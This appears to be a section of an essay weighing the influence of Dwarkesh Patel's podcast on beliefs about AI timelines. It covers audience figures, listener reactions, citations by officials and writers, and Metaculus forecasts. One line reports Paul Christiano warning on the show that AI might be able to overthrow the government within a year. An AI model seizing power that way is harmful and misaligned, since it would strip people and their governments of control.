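Patel has asked powerful guests some uncomfortable questions, and they have come back. In 2023 he asked Amodei whether a foreign state could steal Anthropic's model, and in 2024 he pressed Zuckerberg on what would stop Meta from releasing a dangerous model. Brown-Heidenreich may be right that guests speak freely because Patel avoids controversy, but Patel could probably ask more about how their companies behave without losing access to them.

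## Who listens, and whether the show changed what they believe

People who work on AI listen to Patel, which gives company heads a good reason to keep accepting his invitations. TIME put him on its 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI and called his podcast "vital listening" for those working on the technology. That suggests he has an influential audience, but whether episodes change what listeners believe is much harder to establish.

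### The audience

Patel wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast's August 2024 progress update that hundreds of thousands of people heard about his advertisers through the show. Roytburg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that he had more than a million YouTube followers by October 2025. CreatorDB, a database for advertisers, gave the same rounded figure in September 2026. The show ranked tenth among technology podcasts on Spotify in both the United States and Britain in early June 2026.

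Single videos reach fewer people. The AI 2027 episode had about 333,000 YouTube views at an undated count, and Patel's video of his June 2025 essay on timelines had about 191,000. As a newsletter post, the essay had 1,454 likes by March 2026, compared with 351 for Patel's interview with Ilya Sutskever and 339 for the one with Andrej Karpathy. That comparison favors the essay, because Substack, which hosts the newsletter, had recommended it to its own readers, and because many people hear the interviews in a podcast app and never see the posts.

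Estimates of the total audience are unreliable. CastFox, a podcast analytics site, estimates 682,000 to 2.2 million listeners per new episode. But it also describes the podcast as daily, although a new episode comes out about every 17 days, and gives Australia, Britain and Canada identical shares of the audience.

None of these figures shows how many listeners run AI companies, invest in them or write laws about them. If the channel had 3,000 such subscribers, they would make up 0.3% of a million, too few to detect from the total. Such people might also read the transcript or hear the argument from a colleague who had listened.

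To compare the cost-effectiveness of YouTube channels about AI safety, Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, multiplied the minutes people watched by scores for the audience, the clarity of the message and how far he agreed with it. The audience score is 1 for an average person and usually falls between 0.1 and 100, but it could reach a billion if the American president were the only viewer. Even within the usual range, a guess about who is watching can change the value of the same viewing time by a factor of 1,000.

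Even the time people spend watching is uncertain. Abramovitch assumed that people watch a third of a video, but one of the creators he rated replied that his own most popular podcasts averaged 12%. Karpathy's interview lasts 2 hours and 25 minutes, so the average viewer would watch about 48 minutes at the first rate and 17 at the second.

In 2024 The New Yorker compared the podcast's place among AI "doomers" to Joe Rogan's among jujitsu enthusiasts and Ezra Klein's among liberals in Park Slope, a prosperous part of Brooklyn. A year later The Economist called Patel "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster". These are journalists' impressions, but they are consistent with TIME's view that any influence Patel has is concentrated in a small community.

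### What listeners have said and done

Praise for the podcast is the weakest evidence of its influence. Officials citing an episode, or listeners explaining what it changed their minds about, would be stronger evidence. A shift in forecasts soon after an episode would be stronger still, provided nothing else that week could explain it. The best evidence would come from comparing listeners with similar people who had not listened, but nobody seems to have done that.

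The show gets plenty of praise, much of it from people it did not persuade. Daniel Miessler dismissed the June 2025 essay in a post that also said he thought the world of Patel and would keep watching everything he made. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he heard Andrej Karpathy say that agents would take a decade. He called the conversation "extremely high signal" but had little reason to change his mind, because he noticed that Karpathy meant something different by an agent. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that the episode gave him a lot of ideas, but he disagreed with much of it.

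These people publish their opinions about AI, so they may be unusually hard to persuade. Someone with no firm view could have changed their mind and never written about it. Martin Percy made the related point about Abramovitch's study that YouTube gives no data on whether viewers understood a video or believed anything new afterwards.

Karpathy's episode also produced the most visible reaction. Roytburg wrote that it had sent shockwaves through the tech world. Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs a company that aggregates prediction markets, said that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. John Coogan, a host of the podcast *TBPN*, said the tech community was "experiencing whiplash", because Richard Sutton had criticised language models on *The Dwarkesh Podcast* a few weeks earlier. If these interviews put customers off AI, the effect was small. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't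 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, more than expert forecasters had predicted for the end of that year.

**Officials.** Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had published his case against the "doomer" view in August 2025. That was two months before Karpathy argued for a slower timeline on the show. When an official quotes a podcast guest in support of a view he already held, it shows only that he found the guest useful. There is better evidence of officials' interest in written work that Patel's guests had published elsewhere. JD Vance read AI 2027, and people in Washington talked of a Manhattan Project after Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays.

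Writers now use the episodes as a standard reference for some arguments. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) set out the case for imminent superintelligence in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He linked to the Ryan Greenblatt episode for the claim that automated research will speed up AI, and to the Paul Christiano episode for the claim that superintelligence will quickly follow. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) credited Sutskever with being early to declare an era of research, an idea Sutskever had put forward on the podcast. The podcast has influenced how people discuss AI, but Williams cited the episodes to describe a view before examining it, and he made clear that many people in AI already held that view.

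The best-documented change of mind is Patel's, which came after he talked to Carl Shulman in 2023 and to people from Epoch in 2025. Lambert, a more ordinary listener, came away from the Noam Brown episode more impressed by how much labs could speed up in the short term, but not persuaded that an intelligence explosion was coming.

In August 2025 Patel asked listeners to give to charities that oppose factory farming and promised to match up to $250,000 himself. He and his listeners raised over $2 million. So some of his listeners have money and will act on his recommendation. But they may have already cared about animals, and donating is much simpler than changing their view of when AI will surpass people.

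There is less evidence about the show's effect on careers. Abramovitch and a colleague, Austin, disagreed about whether to include Patel in their study. Austin wanted to include him because important people watched him, while Abramovitch thought very few of his videos were about AI safety. To help settle it, Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. Everyone mentioned Robert Miles, who makes short explanatory videos, and nobody mentioned Patel. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles.

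That result mostly reflects how the question was worded. Someone who took a job in AI safety after hearing Shulman on the show could truthfully leave Patel out of a list of AI safety YouTubers, because Patel also interviews historians and chip designers. A better survey would ask people what first convinced them that the problem was serious, without naming a medium.

### Patel's dates beside a public forecast

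If the podcast shapes opinion, public forecasts might shift after Patel or his guests change their own. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many volunteers, has two long-running questions about AGI. The "general AI" question requires physical skills with a robot as well as mental ones, while the "weakly general AI" question sets an easier standard.

| Date | Patel | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
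| 2023 | 70% chance of AGI by 2040 | Weakly general AI in January 2026 |
| February 2025 | – | General AI in April 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | Weakly general AI in May 2027 |
| May 2026 | The singularity will take "5 years, 10 years" | – |
| November and December 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030, plausibly in 2027 | General AI in April 2030 |

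Patel gave the May 2026 figure on another podcast, TRIGGERnometry, where he called himself a sceptic by Silicon Valley's standards. The rows describe different events, so only the direction of change is worth comparing.

The largest change in forecasts came too early for the podcast to have caused it. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the forecast date for weakly general AI was about 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020. Patel was only beginning to concentrate on AI that year.

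Over the next two years, Patel released long interviews with Shulman, Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who all thought AGI could come soon. Yet by about July 2025, the forecast date for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 16 months later than The Decoder had reported. Patel had also become slightly more cautious, and on Limitless in 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, down from 70%. He and the forecasters may simply have been reacting to the same news, such as the long wait for a clear improvement on GPT-4.

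Forecasts on the harder question show no sign of a lasting effect either. In February 2025 the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 4 April 2030, and in early December 2026 Metaculus gave 15 April 2030. Between those dates Patel released the AI 2027 episode, three interviews about what language models lack, and his own essay predicting superintelligence by 2030.

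The forecast may have moved a long way and come back between the two readings. A constant date also means that the expected wait fell from just over five years to less than three and a half. And because the question includes robotics, someone could accept everything Patel wrote about AI research without changing their forecast. The constant date is weak evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't support the idea that forecasters follow him.

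The order of events is clearer for Patel's biggest change of mind, in November 2026. METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast dates forward on 10 November and named that report as the biggest single reason. Patel's essay came out on 13 November and Christiano's interview on 16 November. Mowshowitz described these events as one wave of people reconsidering their timelines in response to METR. He also noted that Christiano had given three days of talks about the situation, so people could hear Christiano's warning outside the podcast too.

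Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, for working with him on significant parts of the essay's research and writing, so the essay wasn't independent of that earlier forecast. Patel also wrote that he had spent three months debating the question on and off the podcast. His guests probably helped change his mind, along with METR's report and AI's progress in mathematics.

Anyone who followed AI's progress in mathematics had a reason to shorten their timeline without listening to a podcast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, described by Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI did so in September 2026. Todd, who had thought himself optimistic, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems,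 by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September of that year.

Patel doesn't always adopt the views of the people around him. In June 2025 he publicly disagreed with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had supplied many of his ideas, because his own attempts to use language models had gone badly. In November 2026 he said he had been one of the main people arguing that models' inability to learn made them less productive. But several of his friends and guests predicted superintelligence by 2030 before he did.

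### Persuading people, or passing on what insiders think

The simplest explanation for this pattern is that Patel brings views from AI labs and forecasting groups to a wider audience. Lambert wrote in October 2026, a month before Patel's essay, that top researchers in industry had often surprised him by saying AI would outperform them at their jobs within a few years. Epoch AI described a survey in which people close to the field forecast AI's progress during 2025. Half of them already expected human-level AI by 2030.

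At the end of his 2023 essay on scaling, Patel thanked Douglas, Tamay Besiroglu and seven others for comments and discussion. Besiroglu and Douglas later came on the show to argue about the same subject. A listener who heard all three take scaling seriously might have counted three independent opinions, though they had partly formed them together.

An interview that only passes on a view can still change what people believe if they would not otherwise have heard it. An investor or a civil servant might learn a great deal about timelines this way, while an engineer at Anthropic probably learns little from an interview with a colleague. So although the podcast is known as essential listening inside the industry, there is reason to expect it to persuade people less there than outside it.

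Patel may also choose guests whose views fit the current mood, including his own. The three guests who discussed what language models lack appeared in the autumn after his essay about continual learning. Three days after publishing his essay on superintelligence, he released the episode in which Christiano warned that AI might be able to overthrow the government within a year. Someone who heard only those episodes might think expert opinion had swung, when much of the change came from having different guests.

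But Patel often invites people who disagree with him or with the previous guest. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu appeared within two weeks of the AI 2027 interview, and Greenblatt argued for a fast takeoff while Patel still doubted it. Erdil returned in November 2026 to argue against Kokotajlo. Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors Patel, had already announced an October debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla on the panel. It was a successor to the firm's 2011 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. People were arguing about an intelligence explosion long before Patel had a podcast, and many of them would be doing so without it.

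Researchers could measure persuasion directly by asking several hundred civil servants or investors for their forecasts, giving half of them an episode to listen to, and asking everyone again a month later. They would need episodes whose guests held different views, because a good interview might make people more confident of whatever its guest believed.

### What asking for a date does

Patel wrote in his June 2025 essay that he and his guests often "haggle out timelines to AGI". These timelines tend to end up in the episode titles. Besiroglu and Erdil's episode is called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, although Erdil's date for an AI that could do any remote job was 2045, only 20 years away. Fortune's article about Karpathy also focused on his ten-year estimate. Roytburg quoted Karpathy's later comment that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". Many people took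 the interview to mean almost the opposite.

People can easily repeat a predicted date without the event it refers to. Mowshowitz listed several things people might mean by a timeline, including the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. Two people could agree on every one of these and still seem to be years apart because each had answered a different question, as happened with Willison and Karpathy.

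In his conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil, Patel called timelines a big crux, but they took up only the first four and a half minutes and about 15 minutes of predictions for 2027 near the end. The guests spent most of the other hour or so discussing whether to pause, how to deal with China and whether future AI would treat people well. They agreed that a serious plan was needed whichever man's odds were right, so timelines mattered less to what they wanted done than Patel's opening had implied.

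Dates have the advantage that people can check them. Because expert forecasters had given numbers, Todd could show that they had expected AI progress to be slower than it was. Dario Amodei had to explain his 2023 prediction to Patel in 2026 because it had come due. Asking guests "How would you know you were wrong by next year?" would make them say what they were predicting in a way people could also check.
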